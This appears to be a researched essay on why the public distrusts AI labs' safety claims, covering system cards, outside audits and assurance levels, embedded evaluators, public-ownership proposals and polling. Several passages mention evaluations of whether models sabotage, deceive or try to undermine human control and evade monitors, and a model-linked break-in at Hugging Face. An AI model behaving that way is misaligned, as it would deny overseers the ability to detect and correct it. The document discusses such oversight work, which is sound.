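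Someone who had ignored the warning because Anthropic stood to gain from it would therefore have been largely wrong about the model, even if Altman was right about the motive. This is the best single case for judging claims on evidence, but it has limits. The institute did not establish that Anthropic needed to withhold the model, which depends on how attackers and defenders would behave. Confirming the warning also does not support the reassurances in the same system card, such as the conclusion that Mythos did not cross the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic held "with less confidence than for any prior model".

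### Who reads a system card

Public distrust may also matter less than it seems because the public is not the audience for system cards. The Mythos Preview system card runs to more than 240 pages and covers virology trials and analyses of the model's internal workings. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) found in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* that only 47 percent of registered voters had heard of Anthropic, so presumably very few have read its system cards. Their readers are security specialists, regulators, researchers and companies deciding whether to buy. Many can judge a method on its merits, and some can test the model themselves.

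On this argument, only the people who act on a lab's claims need to accept them, and they can do so even if most voters distrust the lab's owners. For example, a bank's security team deciding which flaws to fix first will care whether Mythos finds flaws, and it can check by running the model on the bank's own software.

The argument correctly describes who evaluates the claims, but expert readers are not always disinterested. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA were all launch partners for Mythos Preview, and all four own Anthropic stock. Buyers also have reason to care mainly about risks to themselves, whereas a large cyberattack would also harm people who have never heard of the company. Regulators answer, at least indirectly, to voters. Most people will only hear about a system card from an official, an expert or a journalist, so they need a reason to trust those intermediaries, which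 the argument from audience doesn't provide.

### A refused contract and the missing polls

People who never read a system card may still notice when a lab publicly gives something up. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to give the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, as Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) recounts. The company lost the contract, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk.

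The refusal looks like a stronger signal than the Mythos restriction, but its cost is hard to measure. Semafor's *Anthropic's popularity surges amid Pentagon rift* (2026) cited an estimate by the writer Scott Alexander that defense contracts made up perhaps 5 percent of Anthropic's business. The designation threatened to cost more by barring the company from working with other defense contractors. But Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off* suggested that the lost $200 million might prove Silicon Valley's best marketing spend in years.

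However, a signal should be judged by what the sender expected, and nobody could have been sure of that reward, though some approval was foreseeable. Two days before Anthropic lost the contract, Morning Consult found that 53 percent of adults thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29 percent wanted the military to have full access. The figures appear in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

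No pollster appears to have asked the same question about trust in Anthropic's safety claims before and after the refusal. Just before it, 14 percent of respondents to the ITIF survey named AI companies as the institution they most trusted on AI decisions, but there is no matching figure from afterward. Change Research polled voters in March and found 47 percent siding with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth. That single result split so sharply by party (78 percent of Democrats backed Anthropic, against 14 percent of Republicans) that it may partly measure feelings about the administration. The Axios Harris reputation poll first included Anthropic in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

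The available before-and-after figures measure online conversation and product preference, not trust in the companies' safety claims. The analytics firm Pulsar scored online conversation about the companies out of 100. Digiday reported that Anthropic rose from 61.2 to 63.9 while OpenAI, which had signed its own deal with the Pentagon, fell from 55.5 to 49.3, so most of the change was OpenAI's decline. YouGov (2026) found that the share of AI users who preferred Claude rose by only 0.8 points between February and July, while the share who preferred Google's Gemini rose by 6.8. Search Engine Journal observed that similar brand measures were never designed to show whether people trust a company's claims.

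If the refusal won trust, it had not won over most young adults by August. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of people aged 18 to 34, about 75 percent did not trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly on AI, according to Gizmodo. Without an earlier survey for comparison, we can't tell whether that figure would have been higher had Anthropic kept the contract.

More trust would not necessarily have been good, either. Digiday noted that in the same week Anthropic stood up to Hegseth, it dropped a firm pledge to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee their safety. Someone who believed the company's next system card because of that stand would also have been judging the card's claims by their source.

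## The view that distrust is justified and outside audits can answer it

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that trust is worth having only when the people who receive it deserve it. Bernard Madoff's investors lost their savings by trusting too much, while parents who refused the measles vaccine put children at risk by trusting too little. In another talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." She wanted people to trust only the trustworthy. If the labs' safety claims are unreliable, persuading the public to believe them would do harm.

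O'Neill was wary of polls for the same reason. In a 2007 British poll, 90 percent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 percent said so of journalists. Such answers reflect attitudes to a whole profession, which people can hold without evidence. Someone who distrusts journalists may still have good reason to rely on one of them. Judging a particular person or claim takes evidence of honesty and competence, which is hard to get because dishonest people have to hide their dishonesty.

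O'Neill thought audits should give the audited organization a reason to behave better and give outsiders evidence they can use. She thought some audit systems failed at both. Applied to AI labs, her argument implies that the public is right to withhold belief in a lab's safety claims while the lab evaluates its own models, and has reason to believe them once someone independent has checked the work.

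### What auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for outside audits. Auditors would verify a lab's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against laws, industry standards and its own policies. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI to promote such audits.

The paper argues that publishing more information would not be enough. Some details should stay secret because explaining how a safeguard works can help people break it. Published results are also hard to interpret without knowing how the lab ran the test or whether it left out bad findings. And a lab may use its most dangerous models only inside the company, where the public can't test them. So even if a lab were completely honest, readers couldn't check much of what it told them.

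The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead. A lab's flagship product might be well protected while its staff use a version with fewer safeguards. The lab might change a filter the week after the audit. Or it might secure its public service but store the model's files carelessly, so a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards. Auditors would also look at how the lab uses its computing hardware, since unexplained use could point to an undisclosed training run. And they would look at who makes safety decisions and how.

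### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and his co-authors assign each audit a level based on how much confidence its conclusions deserve. The level does not measure how safe the company is, because a very thorough audit could conclude that the company's safeguards are poor. The cost figures are loose estimates, and the last column gives the paper's view as of January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can see | Rough cost | Feasible |
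|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of training logs; decision records; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
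| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for what they can't see. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out and glaring gaps between a policy and the paperwork, but they would miss deliberate concealment. They would typically conclude that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

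AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the lab's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but the auditors have to assume that the parts they sampled resemble the rest, and they could miss a secret training run.

At AAL-3, auditors may look at anything and follow major decisions as the company makes them. They should catch most concealment if their monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Several teams that share no personnel or tools would try to detect cheating by a well-funded company intent on deceiving them.

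The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. It describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible for now. This limits how well audits can answer distrust of the owners, because people who think rich owners would lie about safety are worried about deception, which the two feasible levels are poor at detecting. The paper concedes that a very skeptical party would not rely even on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

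The standard auditors use also matters. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the framework is good enough. A compliance review of Claude Opus 5 could confirm that Anthropic applied its threshold for automated AI research correctly, but not that it set the threshold in the right place.

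### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

The main objection to audits is that an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays will come to share the lab's interests. Even a mild suspicion of this makes an audit much less informative. In the earlier example, 90 percent of safe models and 10 percent of unsafe ones passed an outside test, so a pass multiplied the odds of safety by nine. If a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the auditor would pass anything the client submitted, they would expect safe models to pass 91 percent of the time and unsafe ones 19 percent, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 4.8. If the chance is 30 percent, the factor falls to 2.5, and the distrustful listener who started with a 0.53 probability that the model was safe ends at 0.74 instead of 0.91.

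Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, that staff wait before moving between auditor and lab, and that payment never depend on the result. In other industries, rules often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees as a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay under such a limit, because there are so few leading labs. They also admit that these rules would solve only part of the problem, since an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or its access to the next model.

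The plan's supporters have interests too. Some of its authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI models and might get more work if audits became standard. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading labs, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was not trying to become the auditor, though it planned some pilots.

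### The Gujarat experiment

There is good experimental evidence on how much payment matters, though it comes from factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked for two years with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator.

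The rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under a new system with four parts:

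- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to remeasure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41 percent did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, a clean report would have raised the probability that a plant complied from 41 percent to only 44 percent. Auditors seem to have favored numbers that would attract no attention. Of their particle readings,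 73 percent fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges'.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new system cut false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This counts against the idea that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors. It also suggests that hiring honest auditors for AI labs is not enough if the labs can replace them.

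Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, although capping a few extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions came mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations, so honest reports exposed the dirtiest plants to the greatest risk.

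The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't establish how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own. Two years was also too short to learn whether the auditors and the colleges would eventually collude.

### Other ways to pay AI auditors

An appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to having the audited lab pay for its own audit. Insurers could pay, or a regulator could run a common fund. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could contribute, or the whole industry could pay a levy to an independent body. The authors don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

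A regulator's fund would come closest to the Gujarat system. Insurers have a strong reason to estimate risk accurately, since they lose money on bad estimates. But this applies only to losses they would have to pay for, and some insurers already exclude harm from AI altogether. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any policy would cover.

Auditors in Gujarat also had advantages that AI auditors lack. A second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment, typically about ten days after the first. Two competent teams of AI auditors could easily disagree about whether a model's deceptive behavior in a test shows a real danger, so rewarding them for accuracy would be harder. Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, whereas Brundage and his co-authors estimated that only a few hundred people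 worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most capable AI.

### Who tests the leading models in late 2026

Government institutes avoid the payment problem because taxpayers fund them. The British AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Mythos Preview, had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at the end of 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less. Before some releases, the two institutes found safety problems that the labs then fixed. But the labs took part voluntarily, so even publicly funded testers depended on their goodwill for access.

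Most private evaluators at that time could use a model only as an ordinary customer would, under confidential contracts. The nonprofit METR had gone further by reviewing Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including an unredacted version of a relevant document. The auditing paper counts this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic worked regularly with outside evaluators, while Meta and xAI did so less consistently.

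Testing a finished model shortly before its release also comes too late to catch some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the break-in at Hugging Face, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees.

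Both leading labs promised something like this in September 2026. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating the company. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.

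OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether its models try to undermine human control, and whether its monitors would notice, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run.
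- Transluce will work on site for six weeks, reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. He concluded that the program fell short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program much more restrictive than Altman's words had suggested.

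Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, are a good test of how independent such work can be. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because they can treat an unexplained refusal as a bad sign. But the protection is limited, because OpenAI will sometimes have good reasons for secrecy and outsiders can't tell which refusals those are.

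The Apollo assessment resembles AAL-2 more than AAL-1 in length and depth, but it covers one kind of risk at one company. A full AAL-2 audit would also examine security and how managers make decisions.

### Whether the public would believe the auditors

Auditors' findings will remain inconclusive even with better access. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko warned that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about both the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. A careful member of the public might therefore discount even an honest audit.

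O'Neill observed that over 20 or 30 years of stricter accountability, in Britain and elsewhere, polls had generally shown trust falling. She did not claim that audits caused the decline, and she accepted that real misconduct explained part of it. But she thought many accountability systems gave ordinary people nothing they could use, such as consent forms that patients sign without understanding. A redacted report on reinforcement learning could easily be just as useless to the public.

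A simple label might be easier to use. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that labels showing an AI system had passed an audit increased trust in the system and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, found that seals did not generally raise trust in an AI system, but did among participants who trusted the institution that issued them. Neither study tested what happens when a lab with very rich owners makes a claim about catastrophic risk, where suspicion may be harder to overcome.

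Labels can also make people trust a lab too much. Financial auditors have long struggled with a public that thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, and a lab could similarly advertise a three-week AAL-1 review as proof that its model is safe. The label would then fail by O'Neill's standard, even if it raised trust in the lab.

People who can't judge an audit themselves have to judge the auditor, so auditors' reputations matter a great deal. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This could reassure people who trust the government more than they trust the labs, but it would do less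 for those who suspect that the labs' owners have bought influence over the government as well.

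## The view that audits are not enough while ownership stays concentrated

Even if an audit judged a lab's safety thresholds as well as its compliance with them, it would not change who decides how much risk is acceptable, who suffers if a model does harm, or who profits if it doesn't. Some critics therefore think the labs' safety claims will lack legitimacy until the public has a share of the control, the profits, or both.

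The case for this view is strongest when everyone believes the auditor. Suppose a new model would bring $10 billion in benefits, with $6 billion going to its owners and $4 billion to everyone else. An auditor finds a 1 percent chance that the model causes a $2 trillion accident, and nobody disputes the figure. The expected damage is $20 billion, twice the total benefit. The owners would bear 5 percent of the damage, through the fall in their shares, and everyone else would bear the rest. The owners therefore expect to gain $6 billion and lose $1 billion, while everyone else expects to gain $4 billion and lose $19 billion. The owners could honestly call this risk acceptable while the public honestly rejected it, and better testing would not settle their disagreement.

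This argument doesn't strictly require public ownership. A legislature could set the acceptable risk, tax the profits and make owners pay for any damage, much as aviation regulators set standards for aircraft they don't own. Liability would work badly in the example, though, because a company worth $1.25 trillion (the valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026) could not pay for $2 trillion of damage. Supporters of public ownership also want more than compensation. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defended government stakes in major companies for their civic benefits, which they think critics overlook.

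### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced the most ambitious ownership proposal on June 18, 2026. His bill would require every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales to give half of its stock to a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Companies would also give up half of any shares they issued later, including shares for employees, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

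The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value each year. Sanders's Senate office estimated in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the payments would start at more than $1,000 for each person in America. Sanders argued that the public has a claim on the money because AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity". Leddy reported in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Norway and Alaska built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled.

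Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. According to the bill's official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one seat would go to an expert in AI safety and no party could hold more than four. The commissioners would have to promote public safety, but also worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

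Half the votes would let the commission block any decision that needs a majority of shareholder votes. But shareholders don't normally vote on model releases, so the commission would influence safety mainly through the board. The bill provides for board representation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. It is less clear how a 50 percent tax would apply to the single share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the general vote.

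The bill would give companies with other lines of business 90 days to separate them from AI. Leddy's account of the terms suggests that businesses outside AI could not own an AI company either, which would seem to rule out stakes like Amazon's in Anthropic. Roll Call (2026) described the bill in June as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### Smaller funds, including the labs' own

OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but OpenAI left open how to finance it and described the ideas in its paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), as "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels quotes the paper at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

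In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5 percent of its stock, worth about $42.6 billion, and wanted other labs to give similar stakes. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) noted that nobody had settled what voting rights the shares would carry. If a fund holding only these shares paid out 5 percent of its value each year, as Sanders's proposed fund would, each American would get about $6 a year.

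Sam Altman has separately suggested that large companies pay 2.5 percent of their market value in shares into a fund every year. If a company issued new shares to do this and the fund kept them all, the fund would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years and half after about 28 years.

Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, and it is exploring a "digital dividend", according to The Financial Express. President Trump has said a public stake in AI companies would be almost "a partnership with the American public". In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, and his administration has since taken direct stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum. Even a donated stake in a lab would probably need approval from Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

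Sanders told the Associated Press that he suspects Altman and Trump want to "buy off the public" with about 5 percent (Newsday, 2026). In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggested that the labs may want insurance against regulation. The timing of OpenAI's offer encourages this suspicion because the offer became public days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, as Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*.

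Sharing the profits without the voting rights would not make the remaining owners more careful. If the owners in the earlier example gave up half their stock, they would expect to gain $3 billion and lose $500 million, so they would still want to release the model. A dividend might make people resent the owners less, but it would not give people a better reason to believe a safety claim.

### Polls on public ownership

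Most Americans support a public stake in AI companies when pollsters describe it briefly. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about making AI companies transfer half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Support was 69 percent among the half of the sample told that "a Senator" had proposed it, and 64 percent among the half shown Sanders's name. Among Republicans, his name lowered support from 59 to 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

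The survey question did not mention the commission, the votes or the forced breakups, and it had no option for people who were unsure. In *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, Stanciuc (2026) gave the survey's wording as one reason for caution, along with objections about property rights and discouraged investment.

In the same survey, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful models before release. At least about 58 percent must therefore want both outside review and a public stake. That fits the view that audits are not enough, but it also fits a general wish to restrain the companies. Verasight did not ask whether a public stake would make anyone more willing to believe a lab.

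Other polls suggest that people care more about receiving money from AI than about having a vote in how AI companies are run. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* found that nearly every group preferred cash payments funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest respondents leaned toward options such as ownership stakes. CSAIP, a group that develops policies for spreading AI's gains, surveyed 56,000 people on 79 economic policies, giving them short arguments for and against. Its report, *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), found that job training and other labor market policies kept significantly more support than ownership and governance proposals.

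### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly would give the public some control without giving it shares. Organizers choose members by lottery to resemble the population, and those members hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban the next year. An assembly on AI could decide how large a chance of catastrophe is tolerable, and auditors could then test models against that limit instead of one the lab chose.

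Existing experiments stop well short of this. Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens in 2024 to advise on European AI policy. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a research model on the results. The participants had no say over which models Anthropic released. Members of an assembly are more disinterested than shareholders because they do not profit from a launch, but they depend on a government or a lab to carry out their decisions.

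### OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that they already restrain their owners. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release could not sue under it.

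The OpenAI Foundation has stronger powers. It appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can halt the release of a model. Commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025 require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety questions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release. A veto may work well in private, but it does little for public confidence if the public doesn't know whether the committee has used it.

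OpenAI's nonprofit board used its most drastic power once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The episode suggests that legal control is weak when the people who hold the equity can quit, although many employees may have acted from loyalty. It is limited as evidence about safety oversight, because a law firm's later review found that the board had not acted over product safety.

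Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power over models. Its trustees elect most of the directors and, according to Anthropic's 2023 description, receive notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. They choose their own successors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without their consent. The directors the trust has elected include the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025.

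It is harder to tell whether the trust has ever restrained the company. Anthropic's safety policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, yet in early 2026 the company dropped its firm pledge to pause training. The trustees may have agreed with the change or lacked the power to prevent it. In either case, having no financial stake in the company doesn't make the trustees public representatives. The public doesn't elect Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors and can't remove them.

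### Evidence from wind farms

The case for shared ownership assumes that people accept a risky or unwelcome technology more readily when they own some of it. Researchers have tested this with wind turbines. In *Does Community Ownership Affect Public Attitudes to Wind Energy?*, Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010) compared the Scottish island of Gigha, where residents own the turbines collectively, with the nearby Kintyre peninsula, where companies own the wind farms. People on Gigha were more positive about their turbines. In *Local Acceptance of Renewable Energy*, Fabian Musall and Onno Kuik (2011) found the same pattern in the German state of Saxony. Residents of Zschadraß, which co-owned its turbines, viewed them more favorably than residents of Nossen viewed their company-owned ones.

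These studies cover only four places, and the researchers could not assign ownership at random. Gigha's residents, who number fewer than 200, had bought their whole island in 2002, and their three-turbine wind farm was much smaller than some on Kintyre. Pride in the purchase or the wind farm's smaller size could explain part of the difference. Community ownership brought residents both income and control, so the comparisons can't establish which mattered.

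The results apply only loosely to AI. An islander can see the turbines, knows the people who run them and can attend the meetings, but an American with one 340-millionth of a national fund would have none of these connections. And the surveys measured whether people liked having turbines nearby, not whether they believed a developer's safety claims. They are some evidence that ownership affects acceptance, but hardly any that a public wealth fund would make system cards more credible.

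### When the public becomes an owner

Greater acceptance may not be a good thing, because people who profit from a hazard may stop objecting to it. *Response to Noise from Modern Wind Farms in the Netherlands* (Pedersen et al., 2009) surveyed 725 people living near wind turbines and found that those who benefited financially were much less likely to be annoyed by the noise at similar sound levels. That does little harm if the only danger is annoyance, but if profits made the public worry less about an AI model without making the model any safer, the public would be a weaker check on the lab.

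In the earlier example, people outside the company would accept the release only if the chance of an accident were below about 0.21 percent. If they received half of the owners' stock, they would accept a chance of up to about 0.36 percent. Some of this change is reasonable, since the release's total benefits exceed its expected damage at any chance below 0.5 percent. But the calculation puts a money value on deaths and depends on voters correctly weighing a yearly payment against a disaster that may never happen.

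The government would have the same temptation. If a delayed launch lowered the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10 percent, the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person. His office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households would still notice the smaller payment and could blame the officials who ordered the delay.

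DeHaven argues that the government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, warned in The Financial Express that the government would become "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off". Kimball (2026) objected in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have reason to make sure the companies never fail. The bill forbids the fund from bailing out AI companies, but officials could still help them with lenient rules or government contracts.

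A more diversified fund would reduce this conflict. OpenAI's paper suggests investing in AI companies and in the wider set of firms that use AI, so a delay at one lab would barely affect the payments. But the fund would own less of each lab, so it would give up much of the control that Sanders wants the public to have.

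## What polls show about who benefits from AI and whether labs are believed

Polls give fairly good evidence that people think AI's owners take most of the gains, and they also find considerable distrust of AI companies. Pollsters have asked much less about whether people believe the companies' safety claims. They have almost never asked whether people doubt the labs because of who gains, though critics and defenders of the labs both tend to assume so.

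### Who people expect to gain

In June 2026, the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 American adults in the workforce for Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive economic policy group. The group's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that 51 percent thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives. Only 6 percent thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and one in seven thought nobody would benefit. The question covered owners of any business that uses AI, so respondents may have been thinking of their own bosses rather than the owners of AI companies such as Anthropic.

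From May 9 to 11, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens the broader question of how likely AI was to create economic gains that benefit everyone. According to YouGov (2026), 64 percent thought this slightly or very unlikely, 28 percent somewhat likely, and 8 percent very likely. Because the question specified "everyone", a person who expected AI to enrich nine people in ten could still answer "unlikely". The answers also don't show who respondents thought would get the gains instead.

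Many people expect AI to help the economy, but they are less sure that they will benefit themselves, and poorer people are the least sure. Just Capital (2026) found that 59 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on economic growth, up from 47 percent the previous fall. The public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries in October 2025 and asked them to choose whether "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI or gain a real advantage from it. According to Edelman's *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), 65 percent of Americans in the poorest quarter by income expected to be left behind, as did 47 percent of the richest quarter. This suggests that the worry is not confined to people who resent the rich.

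Few people seem to base this view on their own finances. In the June 2026 survey that also asked about a public stake in AI companies, Verasight found that 63 percent of adults thought AI companies had made no difference to their personal finances, 25 percent thought the companies had made them worse off, and 12 percent thought they had made them better off.

Pollsters have also asked what the companies are trying to achieve. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May whether AI companies were encouraging the use of AI for each of four purposes. Large majorities answered yes to all four:

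- 78 percent thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power.
- 78 percent thought they wanted to replace human workers.
- 71 percent thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances.
- 68 percent thought they wanted to make tasks easier for people.

At least 49 percent must therefore believe that the companies are pursuing both power and scientific progress. People with that mixed view have reason to doubt a lab's reassurances, but not to assume they are all false.

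A year earlier, most people didn't know enough to say whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented their interests. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 adults in April 2025, 54 percent gave that answer, 37 percent thought their interests were not represented, and 5 percent thought they were.

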